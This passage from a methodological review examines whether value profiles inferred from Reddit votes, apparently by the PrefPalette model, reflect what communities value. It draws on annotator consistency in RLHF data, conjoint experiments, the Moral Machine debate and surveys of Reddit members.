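Even regular members may apply different standards in different places. Park and colleagues compared comments by people who post in both r/askscience and its parody, r/shittyaskscience. They were more sarcastic and humorous in the parody, and less polite and supportive. This is evidence about comments rather than votes, but people who adapt their comments to a forum probably adapt their votes too. If so, votes could accurately record what members reward in one forum without recording a value they hold across situations.

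Moderators also decide which comments people can vote on, and their standards may differ from those of members. Park and colleagues exclude comments that were deleted, edited, or posted more than a day after the original post. Li and colleagues say they follow the same procedures. These exclusions make scores easier to compare, but they can hide a preference. If r/AskHistorians' moderators removed every one-line answer, the remaining votes could show whether members prefer three paragraphs to two, but not whether they would have enjoyed a good one-line answer.

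### How well text explains approval

If members reward an attribute, comments that show more of it should tend to get more votes. Li and colleagues checked this with human ratings of comments from r/AskHistorians. The correlation with votes was 0.10 for stimulation, −0.04 for security and −0.06 for power. For verbosity, which they measured in characters, it was 0.12 in r/AskHistorians and −0.06 in r/HighQualityGifs.

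The order matches the profile, and Li and colleagues take this as confirmation that the attention weights are accurate. But each human-rated correlation is based on only 100 pairs of comments. The 95 per cent confidence interval for stimulation, about −0.10 to 0.29, includes zero and the estimates for security and power. Li and colleagues attribute the small correlations to the many factors that affect preferences. Differences in who saw the comments could also have weakened the correlations.

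In *VASTU*, a larger test, Goyal and colleagues treat the top 5 per cent of a forum's comments by score as valued and the bottom 70 per cent as not valued. Leaving out the comments in between makes the two groups easier to distinguish. But the bottom 70 per cent must include many comments that hardly anyone saw, as well as those that readers disliked.

Even the best language models had an AUROC of only 0.74, where guessing gives 0.5, and Goyal and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to recognise what communities value. Part of the shortfall may come from the labels, which can depend on when a comment appeared and how many people read it. The comment's text doesn't reveal either, so even a perfect judge of a community's taste might score well below 1.

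Those best models were each trained on one forum, but a single model trained on all fifteen did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.73. Most of what the models learned about approval therefore seems to be common to many forums, which leaves less for a profile of any one community to explain. This conclusion is tentative, since the pooled model could have inferred the forum from a comment's topic and applied that forum's standards.

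Some results do point to local tastes. When Goyal and colleagues gave large language models only a basic prompt, the models missed more than 80 per cent of valued comments. They tended to overlook inside references, casual humour and direct personal experience.

Low toxicity did not predict approval. When Goyal and colleagues used an automatic detector to rank comments from least to most toxic, the AUROC was 0.45, slightly below chance. This means that in a random pair of one valued and one non-valued comment, the detector rated the valued one as more toxic about 55 per cent of the time. Because the AUROC varied between forums, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the result is weak evidence that communities prefer toxic comments, but much better evidence against using politeness as a stand-in for what they value.

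Moderation complicates this result too. Goyal and colleagues left out comments that moderators or authors had removed, which probably included many of the most abusive ones. Members may have strongly disliked those comments. The figure of 0.45 covers only votes on the remaining comments, and it would probably have been higher if the removed ones had stayed up and attracted downvotes.

### Do paid annotators have settled preferences?

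Researchers can avoid many of these problems by recruiting annotators, assigning texts to them and hiding other people's ratings. Companies use such ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots to give answers that people rate highly. But annotators have to answer even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should check whether responses reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

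Their argument draws on two findings from behavioural science. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to answer without having a stable opinion, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Paul Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people may choose option A over B but rate B higher, or react differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate".

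Ghafouri and colleagues use these ideas to divide annotators' responses into four types. They looked for examples in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbots' answers, by finding cases where one person had rated an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. There were 44 such cases:

| Type of response | What it reflects | Cases | Example of one person's ratings |
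|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a chatbot's reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | A judgement that depends on what seems important at the time | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, or a fault in the task | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt |
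| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a fully formed one | 1 | 63 and 85 for a chatbot's agreement with a statement about insurrection |

They recommend using only genuine preferences as ordinary training data, excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, interpreting constructed preferences cautiously, and fixing the task when it produces artefacts.

The counts don't show how common each type is among ratings in general. All 44 cases were in the sample because their ratings were inconsistent, and someone with a settled preference would usually rate consistently. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether a text gives people anything to have a preference about. A person who rates a greeting 10 and then 100 might have had a reason for each rating, though it is hard to imagine one.

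Wording affected ratings too. Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts they judged to have the same meaning in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. The same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

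### What happens when researchers remove inconsistent annotators

In PluriHarms, annotators' inconsistency does not appear to be random, so averaging over many people may not remove its effect on the ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases.

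In the abstract, 13.2 points is how much the average rating shifts when these annotators are removed, but in the results section it is the gap between the two halves. If both halves rated the same prompts, a 13.2-point gap would mean that dropping the less consistent half raises the average by only about 6.6 points.

It is also unclear whether the consistent annotators' ratings are better. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent and has a very high average harm rating. Such annotators could account for some of the relationship between consistency and harm ratings. If so, removing the less consistent annotators would make the data more extreme without making them more valid. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

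Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and depended on a prompt's content and wording. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation between annotators, so excluding people with particular traits would not solve the problem.

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many ratings probably reflect stable preferences, particularly when one answer is clearly better than another, and that variation can be informative. Someone who chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and it can be reasonable to train a model on that preference. They are most concerned about judgements about values, such as whether a political answer is neutral or advice is appropriate. Attribute-weight profiles also make claims about values,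 so evidence that people make stable judgements about clear differences in quality may not apply to them.

### Checking votes for settled preferences

Reddit users can skip any comment, so a vote is more likely than an annotator's compulsory rating to reflect some reaction to the text. But that reaction can still depend on the user's mood or on the score beside the comment. Consistency is also harder to check for votes, because a user can vote only once on a given comment and PrefPalette's data contain only totals.

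A researcher could learn more by recruiting members of r/AskHistorians and showing them pairs of the forum's answers in random order, with the scores hidden. The researcher could allow "no preference" as a response and repeat some pairs a few weeks later. If members usually made the same choice both times and preferred the answers that had won on Reddit, the votes would be much stronger evidence of what members like. If their choices were stable but often differed from the Reddit results, the mismatch would more likely come from timing, visibility, herding or who had voted. If their choices were unstable, there might be no settled preference for a profile to describe.

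## What have choice experiments on people shown about inferred weights?

Psychologists, marketers and political scientists were inferring what matters to people from their choices long before neural preference models existed. They usually design the options themselves, so they can show that an attribute affects people's choices, which is very hard to do with Reddit votes. Their studies have also shown that some problems in interpreting weights remain even when a study is well designed.

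### Capturing a judge's policy

In policy capturing, a researcher shows someone many cases described by the same attributes, records a judgement of each, and uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce the judgements. The resulting formula is the person's "policy", which the person may never have put into words. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, describes an experiment of this general kind from 1976, in which Levin, Kim and Corry asked college students to judge students' performance from their mid-term and final exam grades. A regression on one judge's ratings might give

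judgement = 5 + 0.3 × mid-term grade + 0.6 × final grade.

Ten more points on the final exam would raise this judge's rating by 6, and ten more on the mid-term would raise it by 3. Another judge might have the opposite weights, and fitting a separate regression for each judge would show the researcher this. PrefPalette can't reveal such differences between voters because it is trained on vote totals.

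Weights are harder to estimate from real cases than from invented ones. Students who do well in the mid-term tend to do well in the final too, and if the two grades always rose together, a regression could not separate their effects on the judge's ratings. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a student with 90 in one exam and 50 in the other. Attributes of Reddit comments, such as humour and sarcasm, probably also tend to occur together, but Li and colleagues used existing comments, so they could not vary the attributes independently.

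### Choices between random profiles

In conjoint analysis, which became popular in marketing, people choose between descriptions of whole options, such as two cars that differ in price, size and colour. *ConjointNet* (2025) points out that the usual method can test only explicit attributes like size, not implicit ones like cuteness. Most of PrefPalette's attributes are implicit, so it needs trained models to detect them.

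Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal inference in conjoint analysis*, showed that if researchers fully randomise the attributes, they can estimate an attribute's effect without assuming any particular formula for how people choose. They called this effect the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute changes from a reference level to another level. The calculation holds the profile's other attributes fixed, then averages over all their combinations:

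AMCE = E[Ȳ(new level, other attributes) − Ȳ(reference level, other attributes)]

Here Ȳ is the probability of being chosen, averaged over respondents and competing profiles.

Suppose a researcher writes answers to history questions, randomly making each one long or short, formal or casual, and sourced or unsourced, and has members of r/AskHistorians choose between pairs of them. If members choose 58 per cent of the long answers and 42 per cent of the short ones, the difference, 0.16, is the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of length. Except by chance, long answers are no more likely than short ones to have sources or to appear beside a weak competitor, so length must have caused the difference.

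On Reddit, nobody assigns length at random, so a cause that nobody recorded, such as the writer's knowledge, could explain why long answers win.

Even when attributes are randomised, their effects can be hard to interpret, because people guess at what a profile leaves out. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) gives the example of American voters who see a candidate's race but not the candidate's party. Any effect of race on their choices may come entirely from what they infer about party. Researchers generally cannot tell from such an experiment what effect race would have had if the profiles had stated the party.

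Members of r/AskHistorians could likewise assume that longer answers are more accurate. Length would then affect their choices even if they cared only about accuracy. To test whether members value length itself, the experiment would also have to vary accuracy and tell them which answers were accurate.

### Weights depend on what is on offer

An attribute can affect choices only if the options differ in it. In a Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the log-odds of winning, which is the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Suppose such a model has an ordinary coefficient for each attribute score:

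| Attribute | Coefficient | Typical difference between two comments | Shift in log-odds | Chance of winning, if otherwise equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 52.5% |
| Humour | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 62.2% |

One point of benevolence counts for twice as much as one point of humour, but humour has five times the effect on the votes because the comments differ more in how funny they are. If every comment were equally benevolent, the votes would contain no information about how much voters value benevolence. A value that everyone in a forum already follows may therefore not show up in a profile. This could happen with civility in r/AskHistorians if writers have learned to be polite and moderators remove impolite answers.

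A narrow range also makes a coefficient harder to estimate. If an attribute varies a tenth as much, a researcher needs roughly a hundred times as many comparisons to estimate its coefficient as precisely. Reddit comments may seldom differ much in power and security, which have small weights in most of the published profiles.

Decision analysts ran into the problem of range when they asked people for weights directly. They often rescale each attribute so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 10. An attribute's weight should then increase with the range between worst and best, because ten points represent a bigger difference. In Monat's example, a car buyer puts 70 per cent of the weight on price and 10 per cent each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. After rescaling, the cheapest car wins with a score of 7.0 and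 the most expensive gets only 3.0, even though it costs just $200 more and is the best in everything except price. If the weights took account of the ranges, price would get about 18 per cent, and the most expensive car would win with 8.2.

People adjust their weights too little when the ranges of the attributes change. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and compared people's adjustments with those that multiattribute utility theory requires. Monat reports that results on their index, where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none, ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. The bias was smaller when von Nitzsch and Weber derived the weights by regression than when people stated them as ratios.

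Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, also found that direct ratings of importance hardly changed with the range of an attribute's values. According to Monat, these ratings scored 0.12 on the index, compared with 0.63 to 0.78 when people had to trade one attribute off against another.

In decision theory, it is a mistake to weight an attribute without considering how much it varies among the options. But Monat quotes an earlier suggestion by Stewart and Ely that such weights "represented general values or attitudes toward the criteria". If so, a weight that stays the same when the range changes may be closer to a value in Schwartz's sense, since his values hold across situations. A buyer can sincerely say that price matters most to them and still ignore a difference of $200. Weights inferred from votes are more likely to reflect the differences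 between the particular options people voted on.

The mix of options can matter as much as the range. Suppose length raises an answer's chance of being chosen by 30 percentage points if the answer has sources and lowers it by 10 if it doesn't. The average effect of length then depends on how many answers have sources:

| Share of answers with sources | Average effect of length |
|---|---|
| 90% | +26 points |
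| 50% | +10 points |
| 10% | −6 points |

Inferred weights can differ between groups even when their preferences are the same. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai raise this issue for the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which averages over the other attributes and so depends on which profiles the researcher chooses to generate. On Reddit, the profiles are the comments people choose to write. Verbosity could have a larger effect on votes in r/AskHistorians than in r/NoStupidQuestions because people post different kinds of comments in each, even if the readers' tastes were identical.

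Attention weights make the problem harder to correct. A coefficient can be multiplied by the attribute's spread, as in the example of benevolence and humour, but PrefPalette's formula does not fix how an attention weight relates to its attribute's spread. Publishing the spread of each attribute's scores in each forum would at least show where a small weight might reflect little variation in the attribute.

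### Different meanings of importance

In *The validity of attribute-importance measurement*, Van Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues (2007) reviewed the ten most common methods for measuring how important attributes are to people, including methods used in consumer research. They found a lack of validity among all ten, and argued that a main reason is that "importance" has several dimensions. Different methods measure different dimensions, so we shouldn't expect them all to agree.

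Two of these dimensions appear in an earlier paper, *Improving attribute-importance measurement* (van Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues, 2004), which proposes measuring an attribute's relevance and its determinance separately. Relevance is roughly how much an attribute matters to a person in general, and determinance is how much it affects a particular judgement or choice. Most airline passengers would say that safety matters more to them than legroom, but if they believe that all the airlines on a route are equally safe, they may choose by legroom. Safety is then highly relevant but not determinant, and a researcher who saw only their bookings might conclude that they didn't care about it.

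In the 2004 paper, taking reference points into account also improved the predictions of the determinance measures. Reference points are the levels that people compare an attribute with. For example, a reader used to three-line answers may be delighted by three paragraphs, while a regular on r/AskHistorians may find them thin.

Votes seem much closer to determinance than to relevance. A profile could therefore be a good measure of what decides votes but a poor measure of what members consider important. According to Van Ittersum and colleagues, recognising the separate dimensions substantially reduces the apparent lack of validity in the literature. This is plausible, but if researchers can explain any disagreement between a profile and a questionnaire by saying that the two measure different dimensions, no result could count against the profile. Researchers should say beforehand which dimension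 the profile measures and predict where it will agree or disagree with other measures.

### Averages and majorities

Suppose five members of a forum have weights of +0.2, +0.2, +0.2, −1 and −1 on sarcasm. The average is −0.28, although three of the five like sarcasm. If each member chose between a sarcastic comment and a non-sarcastic one that was otherwise equal, the first three would each pick the sarcastic comment 55 per cent of the time and the other two 27 per cent of the time. Overall, members would pick it 44 per cent of the time. A model trained on the pooled choices would learn a coefficient of about −0.25, and its profile might list sarcasm as something the community dislikes.

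Voluntary voting could exaggerate this effect, because people with strong feelings may be more likely to vote. If only the two members who hate sarcasm voted, the model would learn a coefficient of −1.

Political scientists have argued about what this means for the AMCE. Imai (2020), in *Discussion: Conjoint Controversy*, summarises the dispute and reproduces an example from its critics, Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik. Five voters rank four candidates, who are male or female and Republican or Democratic:

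| Rank | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male Republican | Female Democrat |
| 2 | Female Republican | Female Republican |
| 3 | Male Democrat | Male Democrat |
| 4 | Female Democrat | Male Republican |

Within each party, three of the five voters prefer the man. But if every candidate faces every other candidate once, the men get 14 of the 30 votes cast in the six contests and the women get 16, so the AMCE of being male is −1/15. The women get more votes because the female Republican beats the male Democrat by five votes to none. Voters 1 to 3 care more about party than gender, so they choose her despite preferring men, while voters 4 and 5 choose her because she is a woman.

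Abramson and colleagues conclude that the average marginal component effect (AMCE) doesn't reflect majority preferences, because it combines the direction and intensity of people's preferences. Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto defend it as a measure of an attribute's average effect on a candidate's vote share. Imai finds that the two sides agree on what the AMCE is and disagree only about whether it is the right quantity for studying elections.

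A measure that includes intensity is useful because it helps distinguish preferences that many people share from preferences that strongly affect their choices. Nearly every reader may prefer a comment without a spelling mistake to the same comment with one, but the mistake may almost never decide which of two different comments they upvote. A count of how many people prefer correct spelling would make it look like one of the community's main concerns, even though its average effect on votes would be close to zero.

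Whether the average effect is the right quantity depends on what the researcher claims. If the claim is about what predicts votes, it is, and the sarcasm example contains no error, because sarcastic comments do lose more often. "This community values sarcasm" sounds more like a claim about most of its members, and to support that a researcher needs to know how many people favour sarcasm. Some recent studies make this distinction explicit. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports AMCEs alongside the probability that people choose a profile with each attribute, and states that neither is a majority preference.

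Imai notes that estimating the share of voters who prefer an attribute requires a model of individual preferences. Researchers can attempt this when they know who made each choice, but vote totals don't record that. Because PrefPalette's weights can't be negative, sarcasm could have a large weight both in a forum that is split over it and in one where everyone hates it.

### The Moral Machine

The largest experiment to infer group weights from choices was about self-driving cars. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built a website that showed visitors a car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. More than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million such choices.

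Each Moral Machine session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other twelve were split evenly among six attributes of the characters, which were gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number. The website also randomised who would die if the car stayed on course, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Awad and colleagues then estimated nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs). The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones.

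Awad and colleagues also calculated separate weights for 130 countries, each with at least 100 respondents, and grouped the countries by similarity. The groups broadly matched geography and culture. The more a country's answers to the World Values Survey, a large international questionnaire, differed from American answers, the more its weights tended to differ from American weights (correlation 0.49). Because the respondents were volunteers who had found the website, Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the results as conclusive about what societies prefer.

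This experiment avoids many of the problems with Reddit votes. Randomisation separates the attributes, the researchers know which attributes each dilemma contains, and visitors choose without seeing one another's answers. The weights are therefore good evidence of what affected these people's choices. Awad and colleagues go further and treat the weights as a measure of "social expectations" about how cars should behave. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* describes the experiment as having evaluated the moral values that societies place on things like age and social status.

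### When people can choose equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the dilemmas made it hard for people to express a wish for equality. They asked 2,352 Americans and Britons how companies should program self-driving cars. One group had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat men's and women's lives equally. In the first group, 87.7 per cent chose to save women, but in the second, 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment.

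In another study, 993 people chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, while the other's also depended on personal features such as age and gender. Of the participants, 89.9 per cent chose the first car. Bigman and Gray add that if the Moral Machine had asked people to choose between saving black people and saving white people, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but this wouldn't mean that people want to share the road with racist cars.

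In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues pointed out that visitors who thought a car should ignore age could have decided on other grounds, such as who was crossing legally. If millions had done this, the weight on age would have been close to zero. This strong reply exposes a weakness in Bigman and Gray's forced question, which mentions only one attribute, leaving people no other grounds for deciding. Even a slight preference for saving women can lead 87.7 per cent of people to choose them in such a question, whereas the Moral Machine's weight on gender was small.

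The reply also argues that the wording made equality attractive, because the other two options mentioned killing and the equality option did not. Bigman and Gray had already tested a version in which the equality option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent). But for half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording, and 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

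Awad and colleagues had unpublished evidence of their own. After the dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each attribute, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. The results from 585,531 people can be compared with those of the other two methods:

| Attribute | Moral Machine choices | Most common answer to Bigman and Gray's first survey | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Strongly favour saving more | Save more | Save more |
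| Age | Strongly favour the young | Treat equally (about 80%) | Save the young |
| Obeying the law | Strongly favour the lawful | Treat equally | Save the lawful |
| Social status | Favour high status | Treat equally | Treat equally |
| Fitness | Weakly favour the fit | Treat equally | Treat equally |
| Gender | Weakly favour women | Treat equally (97.9%) | Treat equally |

People's slider settings match the weights inferred from their choices, except on status. But the comparison is biased towards agreement because each slider started at an estimate based on the person's own choices, so someone who left it alone or barely moved it would appear to confirm the weight. Awad and colleagues partly address this by separately examining people who moved each slider, and they find the same pattern. The starting position could still have influenced where those people stopped.

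Offering participants other options might change their answers again. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which participants preferred that the car stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this produced the most well-being.

It remains unclear whether people think the young should be favoured. They favoured the young in the dilemmas and on the sliders, but chose to treat young and old equally when Bigman and Gray offered that option in words. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may elicit different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences" that have yet to settle. If so, the weight of 0.49 accurately describes how people respond to one kind of question, but may not reflect a single underlying value.

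Both sides agree that the inferred weight on social status is a poor guide to what people want. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices show an implicit bias against people of low status, and that the same users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it. A sceptic could answer that people merely gave the respectable response on the sliders. But Schwartz defines values as beliefs about what is desirable, so people's considered views of how cars should behave seem better evidence of their values than a bias they would disown.

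Members of r/RoastMe could similarly upvote cruel jokes without wanting a chatbot that makes them. Researchers could give members sliders for directness, sarcasm and the other attributes, starting from random positions, and ask both what they enjoy on the forum and what they would want elsewhere.

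## Do profiles agree with surveys and other independent measures?

If a profile describes what a group values, another measure of those values should give a similar result. Such agreement, called convergent evidence, is most convincing when the other measure has little in common with the model. A questionnaire for a forum's members would share almost nothing with PrefPalette, but the check reported in the PrefPalette paper relies on votes from the same forum.

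### The human check in r/AskHistorians

For the human check described earlier, Li and colleagues picked two attributes with large weights in r/AskHistorians and two with small ones:

| Attribute | Weight in the profile | Correlation with votes | Pairs of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Large | 0.12 | Not stated |
| Stimulation | Large | 0.10 | 100 |
| Security | Small | −0.04 | 100 |
| Power | Small | −0.06 | 100 |

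The order of the correlations matches the profile, but if all four were pure noise, the two attributes with large weights would still have the two highest correlations one time in six.

There are also too few ratings to separate the attributes. To compare correlations, statisticians convert each one to z = artanh(r), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n pairs. For stimulation, z is 0.100 and the standard error is 1/√97, or 0.102, which gives the wide interval already mentioned, from about −0.10 to 0.29. The difference between stimulation and power is

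0.100 − (−0.060) = 0.160, with a standard error of √(2/97) = 0.144.

That is only 1.1 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 26 per cent of the time. If 0.10 and −0.06 were the true correlations, a study with an 80 per cent chance of telling them apart would need about six times as many pairs for each attribute:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.160² ≈ 610.

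This problem was avoidable for verbosity, because characters are easy to count and Li and colleagues had at least 10,000 pairs from the forum. With that many pairs, a correlation of 0.12 would be clearly above zero, though length would still account for only 1.4 per cent of the variation in votes.

The check also assumes that a large weight should go with a positive correlation. PrefPalette's weights have no sign, so if a forum's members disliked stimulating comments, stimulation could correctly get a large weight and still fail the check. The profile for r/AskHistorians is also one of the easier ones to believe. A harder test would have been to rate comments from r/2meirl4meirl for tradition, which ranks first in that forum's profile.

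Even a decisive result would show only that stimulating comments tend to win votes in r/AskHistorians, not what members would say they value or how they would behave elsewhere.

### Commentary that doesn't match the results

Li and colleagues also compare their results with what people already know about each forum, but their commentary sometimes doesn't match their own figures. For r/confession, they stress empathy and supportiveness, although neither is among the attributes they list. They also write that the model prioritises humour and sarcasm in r/humor, but sarcasm isn't among the three attributes they list for that forum.

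In both cases, the commentary fits the popular idea of the forum better than it fits the model's output, which is a reason to discount the authors' impression that the profiles make sense. A fairer comparison would ask people who know the forums but haven't seen the output to list the three attributes they expect to matter most, then count how many match the model's top three. Some matches would occur by chance, since two random lists of three from nineteen attributes have at least one in common 42 per cent of the time.

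### What members say matters in their communities

A more independent source is a survey of Reddit users. Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022), in *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?*, surveyed 2,769 people about 2,151 subreddits between May and July 2021. For up to three communities that they belonged to, people ranked nine values by importance:

- quality of the content
- variety of the content
- diversity of the people
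- trustworthiness of the people and information
- members' engagement with one another
- inclusion
- size
- democracy, meaning members' input into moderators' decisions
- safety, meaning the absence of offensive or harassing behaviour

Quality ranked highest on average, and size and democracy ranked lowest. Some differences between types of community are what one would expect from a valid measure. On a scale spanning eight points, news communities rated trust 2.62 points higher than meme communities, and communities for particular groups of people, such as r/teenagers, rated inclusion 1.21 points higher than communities for sharing pictures and videos.

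These nine values barely overlap with PrefPalette's nineteen attributes, so the survey can't directly test the profiles. It does show that the profiles omit things members value, including quality, which members rank highest, and trust. On r/AskHistorians, verbosity and stimulation may get large weights partly because they correlate with quality.

The survey has its own weaknesses. Weld and colleagues found that a community's averages stabilize at about 15 responses, and they excluded communities with fewer from their main analyses. The 2,769 respondents were spread over 2,151 communities, so most communities fell far short of 15, and only 404 had at least three responses. Participation was also voluntary, and people who answer a long survey about a forum may care about it more than most of its voters do.

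Moderators and other members gave different answers about the same communities. On average, moderators ranked democracy 7.22, where 9 is the least important, while other members ranked it 5.84. Moderators were also less keen for their communities to become more democratic. A profile might therefore agree with a survey of ordinary members, who probably cast most of the votes, but disagree with a survey of moderators, who decide which comments stay up.

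Members disagreed among themselves as well, especially about safety. An average can hide this, just as pooled votes can.

Weld and colleagues also tested whether public data could replace the survey. They used fourteen features, such as a subreddit's age and number of contributors, to separate the top quarter of communities on each question from the bottom quarter. The average AUROC was 0.667 across all questions and 0.660 for those about importance, where 0.5 is guessing. The model predicted the importance of trust very well (0.922) but did no better than guessing for safety. The figures for single values are rough because the test set, a fifth of the 404 communities, included only about 40 from the top and bottom quarters.

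Predictions based only on a forum's age and size provide a baseline for testing profiles. If learned weights contain information about what members value, adding them should improve these predictions.

### Values extracted from upvoted comments

Another approach is to identify values in the comments that communities upvote, then compare them with what people say in surveys. Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, took 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022. They asked GPT-4o to explain each comment's success in up to three keywords. After merging similar keywords, they had 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. Humour and relatability appeared in nearly all the communities in both years.

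In a manual comparison, the extracted values included 11 of the 29 subcategories that Weld and colleagues had earlier drawn from Reddit users' survey answers. Many of the others, such as community size, can't be seen in a single comment, and leaving those out gives 11 of 18. The extracted values also matched 14 of the 21 attributes that moderators had said they wanted to encourage.

This is agreement about which values exist on Reddit, which is much weaker than agreement about how much each one matters in a given community. Two lists can contain the same values even if the rankings of those values differ in every community. The researchers also did the matching themselves, and with more than sixty values to choose from, some matches were likely.

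The extraction also cannot show which values made comments successful, because it covered only successful comments. GPT-4o was asked to explain why each comment succeeded, and it declined to give a reason in only 135 of the 16,000 cases. In a sample of 160 comments, two annotators judged that 77 per cent of the extracted values were present, with fairly good agreement (0.61, where 1 is perfect). But a comment can be funny without having won votes for being funny. To show that humour matters, one would have to find it more often in successful comments than in unsuccessful ones.

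Goyal and colleagues compared comments with high and low scores for prosocial behaviour, a combined measure of supportiveness, agreement and politeness. More prosocial comments were less likely to be highly upvoted in 76 per cent of the subreddits with statistically significant results for 2016, and in 82 per cent for 2022. Yet moderators surveyed in the study most often wanted to encourage prosocial behaviour. Supportiveness and politeness are also PrefPalette attributes, so a profile that correctly described the votes in these forums would probably conflict with what their moderators want. Moderators and voters could really want different things, or upvotes could be a poor record of what people find desirable.

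### Values in posts, compared with surveys of places

Profiles of states and countries are easier to check than profiles of most forums because good surveys of residents already exist. Borenstein and colleagues used their text classifier to measure how strongly tradition featured in the subreddits of the fifty US states. The results had a rank correlation of 0.55 with a survey of conservative ideology and 0.63 with a survey of religiosity.

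These correlations are encouraging, but neither survey was a values questionnaire. The Reddit measure also recorded whether tradition came up, not whether people favoured it, and r/atheism scores very high on it. The correlation with religiosity may arise only because people in religious states argue about religion more. The comparison also covered only tradition, so there is no discriminant evidence. If security or achievement correlated with religiosity equally well, the result would be weak evidence that the measure captures tradition in particular.

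The researchers then tried a harder test, comparing all ten of Schwartz's values with questionnaire results from other countries. Of 49 national or cultural groups with questionnaire data, 32 had enough Reddit posts in the local language. The researchers machine-translated these posts into English. The correlations for the ten values averaged −0.03 and ranged from −0.31 for benevolence to 0.22 for tradition.

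With 32 countries, a correlation must be above about 0.35 or below about -0.35 to be distinguishable from zero, so the results for single values are inconclusive. The average is more informative, because strong agreement on most values would be unlikely to produce an average of zero. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that Reddit users differ from the people who answered the questionnaires, and that people online tend to react to events and to one another. They advise against using online behaviour as a direct proxy for offline values without further qualitative study.

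Both tests concern values that people express in posts, not weights learned from votes. The researchers kept only posts and comments with at least ten upvotes, but they didn't estimate how much any value affected the votes. PrefPalette's weights could match the same questionnaires better or worse than these expressed values do.

### Stated priorities and inferred weights in the same people

The most direct test would compare learned weights with the stated priorities of the people whose judgements produced them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, did this for individuals, using the PRISM ratings of chatbots' answers. Before talking to any chatbot, 1,396 participants rated the importance of seven attributes, including factuality, creativity, safety and fit with their own values. They then rated 29,347 answers. Up to four models answered the same prompt,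 so the researchers could compare one person's ratings of different answers to the same question.

Whether stated priorities matched the ratings depended on how the researchers measured the attributes. When they used a feature computed from each answer's text to approximate the wording of the survey question, people who said an attribute mattered to them did not reward it more than others did. But people did favour answers from models with a reputation for being strong on what they said they cared about, where reputation meant how strong other participants thought the model was on that attribute.

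PrefPalette's attribute scores also come from text, so this result affects how we interpret a mismatch with a survey. If the weight on empathy did not correlate with members' answers about empathy, the members might lack insight into what they value, or the predictor might not detect what they perceive as empathy. The positive result for reputations also needs careful interpretation, because reputation describes a model's answers in general, and people may have been responding to a wider impression of quality.

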